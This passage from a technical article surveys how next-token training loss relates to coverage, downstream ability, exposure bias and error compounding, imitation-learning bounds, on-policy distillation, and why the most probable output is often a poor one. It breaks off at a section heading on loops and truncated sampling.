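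Neither term contains the largest ratio p/q, which can make the KL divergence enormous. The sequence length H enters only through K. For a simple class of autoregressive models with d parameters, ln K(α) is roughly d × ln(BH/α), where B is the size of the input features. Doubling H adds only about 0.69 × d to ln K(α) but doubles the lower bound H/(4n) on the KL divergence.

The proof compares the trained model with the true distribution p on the training data. The theorem assumes that p belongs to the model class, so the model with the highest likelihood must do at least as well as p. If a model gives 100 of 1,000 training outputs a thousandth of their true probability or less, it falls at least 100 × ln 1,000, or 691 nats, behind p on those outputs. Moving the freed probability to the other 900 typically recovers about 95 nats. The model can make up the rest only by fitting chance patterns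 in the training data, and the variety of the class limits this gain. A model with such poor coverage is therefore unlikely to have the highest likelihood. The coverage profile counts an output once whether its true probability is 1,000 or 10⁴⁰ times the model's, although the larger ratio adds far more to the KL divergence.

The theorem concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, which real training only approximates. Chen, Huang and colleagues construct a class of simple autoregressive models for which a single pass of plain gradient descent does worse. After T steps, the coverage failure can still be of the order of H/(T × ln N), so longer sequences need more training. Dividing each averaged gradient by roughly its own size removes the dependence on sequence length from their bound. They suspect that Adam, a widely used optimiser that also rescales gradients, has a similar advantage,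 but they have not proved it.

The assumption that the model class contains the data distribution is almost certainly false for a finite network trained on human text. Without it, the guarantee for maximum likelihood is generally weaker.

### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained small transformers to find paths through a graph. Each prompt lists the connections between numbered points and gives a start and a finish. Eight layers of four points each separate the start from the finish. Six of the layers have only one point that leads onwards, and the other two have one even-numbered and one odd-numbered point that do, so there are four valid paths.

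The training data contain only one of these paths for each graph. In 90% of graphs, the recorded path takes the even point at a fork in an even-numbered layer and the odd point in an odd-numbered layer. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. The prompt determines which rule applies, but working it out requires a calculation over half of the points. The network did not learn that calculation.

A simplified calculation shows why this separates loss from coverage. Suppose the model has learned both rules but can't predict which one applies. It can give them equal probabilities or match their frequencies in the data.

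| | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss for the choice of rule | 0.693 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success in ten attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| Cov₅ | 0% | 10% |

Matching the frequencies gives the lowest loss and the best results on a single attempt. But for every graph that follows the rarer rule, it makes the right path only a tenth as probable as it is in the data.

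In the experiment, the network first trained on a mixture in which the two rules were equally common. It then trained for 50,000 steps on the 90-to-10 mixture, with new graphs at every step so that it could not memorise examples. The KL divergence fell throughout this second stage, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened in the second half. When the program drew many samples, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

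A developer can't compute the coverage profile for human text, because it depends on the unknown distribution p. *The Coverage Principle* therefore proposes a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each version and each rival, a program counts the held-out texts to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the version does. It then selects the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, versions selected this way did better under repeated sampling than those selected for the lowest KL divergence.

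A second experiment varied the length, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. Of the graphs, 94% had only one valid path, 5% were hard, with forks in half of their layers and a rule too difficult for the network to learn, and 1% had a random recorded path. If a model guesses at each fork, its loss on a hard graph is 0.693 nats per fork, or 2.8 nats with 8 layers and 8.3 with 24. The share of hard graphs, however, stays at 5% for every length. As expected, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the final coverage did not change with it.

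The researchers designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the experiments show that loss and coverage can diverge, and why, but not how often this happens in language models trained on ordinary text.

### Same loss, different abilities

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) gives evidence that models with equal losses can differ. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained networks to fill in hidden words, a task related to next-token prediction. They generated the text from artificial sources, such as a random grammar, so they could calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features to identify grammatical categories that do not appear in the text.

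| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added objective meant to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| A table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor had the least useful features. On three kinds of text, larger networks also did 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues linked the differences to flatness, meaning that small changes to a network's parameters hardly raise its loss. They proved that the random noise in gradient descent moves a network towards flatter solutions once the loss reaches its minimum.

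These results are consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which concerns a model's outputs. Two networks with identical output probabilities have the same utility when people use those outputs directly. But their internal features can be very different, which matters when someone trains the network further or builds something on top of it.

The setting was also unusual. The differences were clearest when the loss was almost at its minimum, and Liu and colleagues noted that getting that close is impractical on large, real datasets. One of their networks had been trained to have poor features. The experiment is good evidence that loss doesn't determine ability, but weak evidence about the models that developers choose between.

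### Forecasting task scores from the loss

Among models trained on ordinary text, loss often predicts ability well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies which found that models with the same loss tend to have similar task scores, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. In the best cases, plotting the score against a suitable transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, gives a straight line. Developers can then fit the line to small models and extend it to predict how well a larger model will do.

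Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how reliably task scores improve as the loss falls, using results from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the study's 46 common tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped.

Loss can still matter for tasks in that 61%. Sudden jumps in performance are still improvements, although they are hard to predict from small models. A task can also show no trend because the models tested have losses that are too similar. This happened with one group's models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The trend was clearer among another group's models, which covered a wider range of losses.

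The comparison also depended on which text researchers used to measure the loss. Models trained on different collections have to be compared on a common text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on program code, even though the models and their answers were the same. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage, the two collections looked equally good when the loss was measured on one of these texts and clearly different when it was measured on the other.

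Details of the test made a difference even when the training text and the task were the same. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. Before relying on a forecast, developers therefore need to check that the trend exists for their own models and version of the test.

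Keeping the training text fixed seems to remove much of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this finding in their method but do not test it independently. It would justify using loss to choose between two network designs, but not between two collections of text.

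Their own experiments suggest that poorly chosen training settings explain some of the problems with forecasts from small models. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to try to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. With only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. It was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations with a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

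Better tuning therefore makes the loss easier to predict, which removes one source of error from forecasts of task scores. But even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer couldn't reliably predict scores on a task where ability jumps suddenly.

### When longer training makes the finished model worse

Companies usually fine-tune a pre-trained model before releasing it, for example on instructions and good answers. A model with a lower pre-training loss can turn out worse after this step than one with a higher loss. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. They fine-tuned each on the same data and chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

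Before fine-tuning, longer pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was about as good as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The versions came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete schedule, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. At first, the improvement from more training outweighed this added damage, but beyond a certain point, more training made the noisy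 models worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

Gentler fine-tuning does less damage but also teaches the model less, which makes the problem harder to avoid. It may not arise in every model, though. It did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so OLMo-7B may not have trained for long enough. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on far more than either, at 4,500 tokens per parameter, but these experiments don't show whether the extra training did any harm.

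Fine-tuning can also go on for too long, even while the model's single answers improve. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B by maximum likelihood on the answers to 12,000 competition maths problems. The model had to answer directly, without working, and they tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the data.

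| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who looked only at single answers would choose the last version, and one who could check 256 answers per problem would choose the first. Pass@1 and pass@N can rank models differently only when averaged over several problems, because on a single problem pass@N is 1 − (1 − pass@1)^N, which rises whenever pass@1 rises. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.1. The first model has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%. But its pass@N stays at 50%, while the second model's reaches 52% with 7 samples and 90% with 22.

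Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that, with each training pass, their model gave more probability to its most likely answer on the test problems. Many of these confident answers were wrong, and when they were, additional samples mostly repeated the same mistake.

They corrected this by training on the probability of finding the recorded answer y at least once in N attempts:

loss = −ln [1 − (1 − q(y | x))^N].

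With N = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With N = 256, its gradient relative to that of cross-entropy is 88% as strong for an answer with probability 0.001, 21% as strong at 0.01, and practically zero at 0.05. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of answers that 256 samples would find anyway. The change improved pass@N for large N but made single answers worse, so a developer has to know how people will use the model before choosing the loss.

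The effect was much milder when the model learned from complete worked solutions. Ordinary training gave a pass@64 of 61.7% after three epochs and 60.9% after five, while the modified loss gave 64.3% after five. The comparison also involves repeated training on a small set of problems, which lowers the loss on those problems even if the loss on new ones stops falling. It is therefore not clear evidence that a lower loss on unseen text makes repeated sampling less successful.

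Pre-training on a large corpus may work the other way. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly each training step favours the recorded token. When the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, one setting made the push 14% stronger than in ordinary cross-entropy training, and another made it 18% weaker. They trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text. The settings led to similar perplexities, but the stronger push made predictions more confident and the weaker one made them more varied.

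The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, and some then had reinforcement learning on maths problems. The more confident models did better after reinforcement learning, at both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, even though varied predictions might be expected to help a model discover new solutions. Confidence may reflect knowledge more often when it comes from 500 billion tokens of varied text than from four passes over 12,000 answers, but neither team tested that explanation.

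## Do errors compound because the model never trains on its own output?

According to the exposure-bias argument, long outputs tend to go wrong because an early error in generated text creates a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

### LeCun's formula

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, for many years chief AI scientist at Meta. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive language models "doomed". He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

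P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01, this is 0.37 for 100 tokens, 0.13 for 200 and 0.00004 for 1,000. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix the problem, and he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model handles nine problems out of ten perfectly and gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its 100-token answers are correct, whereas the formula gives 37%.

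The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. One commenter in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. To see how much recovery matters, suppose that at each token a model that is on track goes off track with probability 0.01, and a model that is off track returns with some fixed probability.

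| Length in tokens | On track at the end, no recovery | 1% chance of recovery per token | 20% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

If there is any chance of recovering from a mistake, the probability levels off instead of falling to zero. This helps only if a corrected mistake does no harm, as when people judge only the final answer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) proposes testing which kind of model better fits real systems in which a checking program guides generation.

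LeCun's formula also contains nothing about training, so it would apply equally to a model trained on its own output if that model made an error with probability e after each correct prefix. In the exposure-bias argument, the error rate also rises after the first mistake. Researchers studied this effect in robots before they studied it in language models.

### Text generation as imitation

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's decisions, such as how a driver steers. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the program to recorded decisions in the situations the expert encountered. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the expert is a human writer, the situation is the prefix and the decision is the next token.

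Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly such a program can do. Suppose it makes the wrong decision with average probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over H steps, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

H²ε.

One factor of H arises because the program can make its first mistake at any of H steps, and the probabilities of these first mistakes add up to at most Hε. The other comes from the steps that remain after that mistake, of which there are up to H. Each may incur a cost of 1, because the program may be in a situation that the expert never reached, where its training gives it no guidance.

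If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε = 0.001, a model that always receives the correct history makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If it continues from its own output instead, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong. Over 200 steps, that average rises to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

Some tasks do produce this quadratic growth. Suppose a program that uses only two symbols has to keep repeating the previous one, and at each step it slips with probability 0.001. A wrong symbol then persists until another slip reverses it, so 100 steps contain 4.7 wrong symbols on average. This agrees with Matti Kääriäinen's 2006 formula. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites that formula as evidence that the bound cannot be improved in general.

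Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the program on the situations it gets itself into:

1. The program learns from recordings of the expert.
2. It then acts on its own, and the researchers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what to do in each of those situations.
4. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data, train the program again and return to step 2.

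After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one version of the program has an extra cost of at most about u × H × ε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations the program reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a driver can bring a drifting car back within three steps, u is 3, and the bound over 100 steps with ε = 0.001 is about 0.3, plus the constant. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H. DAgger therefore guarantees linear growth only when the expert could recover from the program's mistakes. The situations the program reaches may also be harder to handle than the expert's, in which case ε will be higher than under behaviour cloning.

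Step 3 was the obstacle for language, because nobody would write the correct next word for each of millions of faulty prefixes. Scheduled sampling avoided this labeling by keeping the reference's next word as the target, which made the objective inconsistent.

### A guarantee that does not depend on length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid this growth. The result requires the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy) and a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. The total reward for a sequence must also stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, however long the sequence is.

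The idea is easiest to see when the expert is deterministic and always makes the same decision in the same situation. Suppose there are K candidate models, each of them deterministic too, and one copies the expert perfectly. Take a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a share s of all sequences. Each training sequence has probability s of containing such a departure. The candidate then gives a recorded token probability zero, and its loss becomes infinite. It survives n training sequences with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−sn). The probability that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most K × e^(−sn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

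s = ln(K/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 100,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, s is 0.00018. So with 99% probability, the chosen model departs from the expert in fewer than one sequence in 5,000, whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand. The model has more chances to make an error in a longer sequence, but faulty candidates are also easier to rule out during training.

This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If a faulty candidate departs from the expert in a fixed share of sequences, its error rate per step is lower when sequences are longer. The Pinsker bound became useless at 200 tokens for the same reason, since that calculation held the excess loss per token constant as the text grew.

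Human writers are not deterministic, and the guarantee is weaker for experts who vary. It then uses the Hellinger distance D between the data distribution p and the model's distribution q:

D² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))², with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

As Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result, D² is at most 2 ln(K/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, and the model's average utility is at most D below that of the data. This bound still doesn't contain H. With the same numbers as before, D is at most 0.019, so the shortfall could be about 2% instead of 0.02%. Reducing this limit tenfold takes a hundred times as much data, whereas ten times as much is enough for a deterministic expert.

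However, the number of candidates, K, can itself depend on the sequence length, H. If a model had separate parameters for every position, ln K would grow with H. Language models use the same parameters at all positions, which limits this effect. If each token has its own reward, so that the total can reach H, the possible shortfall also grows with H.

Foster, Block and Misra also trained imitators on episodes of different lengths, using a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. For a given number of demonstrations, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the gap between imitator and expert. Their language experiment used an artificial language of matched brackets, so it gives little evidence about human text. They also proved that when the expert is deterministic, consulting it during training, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement without further assumptions about the models.

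### When no model in the class fits

Real language models are almost certainly misspecified, and Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens to the guarantee in that case. They compare the trained model's squared distance from the data with that of the best model in the class:

D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best model) + an error that vanishes with more data.

If C is close to 1, training finds nearly the best available model. For next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss, they show that C can be of the order of H. Suppose the best model has a squared distance of 0.001, which limits its loss of utility to 0.03. Ignoring constant factors, the trained model's squared distance could be 0.1 for 100 tokens, which limits its loss of utility only to 0.32. At 1,000 tokens the limit is 1, so nothing is guaranteed. More data does not help, because this error comes from choosing the wrong model in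 the class.

Minimizing the logarithmic loss can select a bad model because the loss has no upper limit. Suppose one candidate matches the data perfectly except that it gives probability zero to a text that occurs once in a million. A second candidate produces nonsense but gives every text some probability. Once the rare text appears in the data, the first candidate's loss is infinite, and maximum likelihood selects the second. A softmax prevents probabilities of exactly zero. If the true probability of a token is never more than W times the model's, C is at most about H × ln W, although reliable results then require an extra step of comparing several trained models.

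The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues use a statistical method, the ρ-estimator, which compares every candidate with every rival on whole sequences and limits how much one sequence can count. If a candidate gives a recorded text only 10⁻⁸ of the probability that a rival gives it, the candidate's logarithmic loss on that text is 18.4 higher than the rival's. The ρ-estimator's penalty is 0.9998, and its penalty for a single sequence can never exceed 1. With this method, C does not depend on H. But training then has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

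Rohatgi and colleagues proved that changing the loss at each token can't prevent C from growing at least in proportion to H. This holds even with unlimited data, for any method that fits one position after another without regard to later positions. Their proof uses an extreme example, in which the models share no parameters between positions and the best model's squared distance from the data is 2^−H. For 100 tokens, this squared distance is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even a hundredfold increase would be unnoticeable. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but the example does not show that next-token training causes visible harm.

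They also asked whether a different kind of algorithm could do better in a reasonable time. They studied simple models that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor C of the form e^((ln H)^(1−c)) for a fixed c above zero, which grows more slowly than any power of H. This result does not rule out a factor such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduced the factor to about H/K by learning blocks of K tokens at a time, but the required data and computation rise steeply with K.

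These results weaken the claim that training on true prefixes by itself makes errors compound. True prefixes are enough to prevent compounding if the model class contains the data distribution and training finds the best fit. Real language models' classes don't contain the data distribution, so their errors may grow with length, but we can't predict from a worst-case theorem how fast they grow in practice.

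### What happens in real models

Early measurements seemed to show little compounding. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), Tianxing He and colleagues had language models continue both human prefixes and prefixes the models had written. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of human prefixes should have been much better, and the gap should have widened as the prefixes got longer. The gap was small and didn't seem to grow with length. The models could even return to reasonable text after a prefix of shuffled words, which He and colleagues called self-recovery.

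Kushal Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). They had a model generate text and measured how far its next-token predictions along that text were from a reference model's. Errors accumulated more than the error rate on human prefixes would predict, and this accumulation was associated with worse text. Perplexity does not capture it because researchers compute perplexity on human prefixes.

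Both studies used small models by today's standards. Their findings can both be true because they measured different things. An open-ended text can change direction and still read well, so a model has many ways to recover from an error. In a long calculation, one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. In DAgger's terms, u is small for open-ended text and large for long calculations.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long calculations. Given a table of words and numbers, the models had to look up one word after another and keep a running total. They had all the knowledge and the plan they needed, so failures came from carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out whether length alone was responsible, the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The more errors this record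 contained, the more new errors the models made.

The exposure-bias argument predicts this effect. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer were less prone to it, but larger models were not. Unfamiliar prefixes may not be the cause, though. A page with many wrong sums was probably written by someone who is bad at sums, so a model that predicts human text well should predict more wrong sums to follow.

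Sinha and colleagues also point out that compounding makes small improvements valuable. By LeCun's formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9%, the number is 693.

Noise in training can also cause errors to build up. Gradient descent estimates each update from a small sample of the data, so the parameters keep shifting slightly. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2024), Block, Foster and colleagues found that these shifts hardly changed the loss but caused large swings in performance over long sequences. Averaging the parameters over recent training steps greatly reduced the swings in both control tasks and text generation, without changing the prefixes the model trained on.

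### When teacher forcing hides the hard part

LeCun's argument assumes that the model predicts the next token well after a correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe tasks in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning even this. The model fails at the first step of the answer, before errors can accumulate.

Their example is a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path that leads to the goal. For example, suppose the points have these numbers:

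- 7 → 12 → 30 → 5
- 7 → 41 → 8 → 66
- 7 → 23 → 19 → 88

The start is 7 and the goal is 66, so the correct answer is 7, 41, 8, 66. A person can solve this by working backwards. Only 8 leads to 66, only 41 leads to 8, and 41 comes directly after the start.

Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't have to do this for most of the answer. To predict 8, it receives the correct prefix "7, 41" and can look for the connection that begins with 41. The next step works the same way. The shortcut fails only for 41, because three connections begin with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

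Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first choice still provides a training signal for working backwards. To get that choice right, the model has to learn the whole backward search at once. If each of five steps has ten possible operations, only one of 100,000 combinations may work, and a combination with four correct steps does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions about the learning algorithm, that the time needed to learn the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

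The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 graphs, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape and size, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when there are five paths. Two further tests supported the explanation. In one, the networks chose the right first point only as often as guessing would. In the other, the researchers supplied the first point of a random path, and the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

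On long paths, this failure would barely raise the average loss. A model that guesses evenly among three paths has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on the first choice and almost none afterwards. If the path has 100 points after the start, the average loss is 0.011 nats per token, but two thirds of the model's answers are wrong.

Changing the training removed the failure in some cases. When the networks had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. In another version, the researchers replaced the correct prefix with uninformative tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. Most networks then could not learn even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. In one such case, they learned the last points of the path first, which suggests they had found the backward solution.

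Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program that checks and corrects the output can extract a plan the model never learned. But on these small graphs, such a program could find the answer by trial and error. If a model guesses evenly among five paths, at least one of ten attempts will be right 89% of the time. Trial and error stops working when a task has several such choices in a row, because six choices with five options each give 15,625 combinations.

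Later work casts doubt on whether teacher forcing alone causes the failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found other settings in which networks do learn the task with teacher forcing, so the original failure, though real, is not an inevitable result of the objective. The paper attributed part of the difficulty to how the task is presented. Training on the same graph with several different goals helped, presumably because it makes the role of the goal easier to learn.

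*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual training but changes the text, copying a piece of the later text, such as the goal of a plan, to an earlier position between special markers. The model then learns to state the goal before it writes the steps. The success of the backward version also suggests that a model that can write notes before answering could first trace the path from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their training data contain no such intermediate steps before the difficult choice.

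It is unclear how often ordinary text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, as an example, stories in which the author has to plan a character's past before writing the opening conflict. A model might learn to resolve conflicts from the details already in the text without learning to plan those details. They present this as a conjecture and acknowledge that it would be hard to test.

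### Training on the model's own prefixes

Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon returned to imitation learning in *SequenceMatch* (2023). Their method compares text that the model generates with text from the data, and penalises the model for writing sequences that people would not write. It also gives the model a backspace token that deletes the previous token. In DAgger's terms, this lowers u, because the model can delete a wrong token from the prefix. The method outperformed maximum likelihood on text generation and arithmetic, but the model has to generate text during training.

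On-policy distillation solves DAgger's problem of finding an expert by using a stronger language model. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training, called the student:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, computes next-token probabilities after every prefix of that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.

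A common loss for step 3 is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, averaged over the student's own prefixes. This reverses the direction used in maximum likelihood, so it penalises the student most for tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability. The teacher can score all positions in one pass, but the student has to generate its answer one token at a time.

The target now fits the text the student generated. After "I took a walk", a teacher would predict a full stop or a phrase such as "in the park", not the second "walk" that scheduled sampling could set as the target.

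In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues varied how much of the training text came from the student. A larger share generally gave better results on summarisation, translation and arithmetic. The teacher was the same in each case, so access to a stronger model does not by itself explain the improvement. *MiniLLM* (2023), by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, measured accumulated error as Arora's study did. The excess error kept growing with text length under ordinary distillation, but it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens when the student trained on its own text.

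By 2025, developers were using the method for reasoning models, including Qwen3. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the score of a student model that had already trained on 400,000 worked solutions rose from 60% to 70% on a mathematics competition in about 150 training steps.

There is some theoretical reason to expect distillation to be easier than learning from text alone. The hardness result of Rohatgi and colleagues does not apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities, which a teacher model supplies. But their lower limit on C also applies to some interactive methods, and they leave open whether other interactive methods could achieve a smaller C.

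The teacher's predictions may also be poor where the student needs them most, because the teacher has rarely been given prefixes as bad as a weak student's. And developers of the strongest models have no better model to use as the teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) addresses this second problem by using one model in both roles. The teacher is given the problem and a worked solution, while the student is given only the problem. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. This removes the need for a stronger model but requires problems with known correct solutions.

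## If the model has learned the distribution, which output should it give?

Maximum likelihood is a rule for choosing parameters. A trained model assigns some probability to every possible output, so a program still needs a rule for choosing one. Picking the most probable output resembles maximum likelihood but needs its own justification, and it can fail even when the model is perfect.

Suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and a model has learned this exactly from records of 100-toss runs. The most probable single run is 100 heads, because swapping any head for a tail lowers the probability by a third. Yet that run has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Each run with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, and together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of all runs contain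 between 50 and 70 heads.

Sampling from this model produces realistic runs, while greedy decoding and searching for the most probable run both produce 100 heads. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, relate the odd behaviour of translation models to this effect, which information theorists study as typicality.

### The most probable translation is often empty

No program can check every possible translation, so translation systems have mostly used beam search. The program keeps a fixed number of prefixes, say ten, extends each of them with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the ten most probable results. This finds a probable translation, but not always the most probable one.

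Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the model's most probable translation exactly. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a prefix becomes less probable as it grows. Their program starts with the probability of the beam-search translation as a threshold and abandons every prefix that falls below it. When it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold. They ran it on 2,169 English–German news sentences.

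| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

In the main model, the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. The usual search programs worked well only because they often failed to find the most probable translation. In a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

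The empty translation has an advantage because it consists of a single token, the end marker. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023) reports a similar experiment in which a model typically gave the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 20,000. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a lower probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

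Banning very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still less than half its length. But when they fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on about half of the test set, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. The model could therefore rank translations of equal length quite well, and went wrong mainly when comparing translations of different lengths.

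### Loops and truncated sampling

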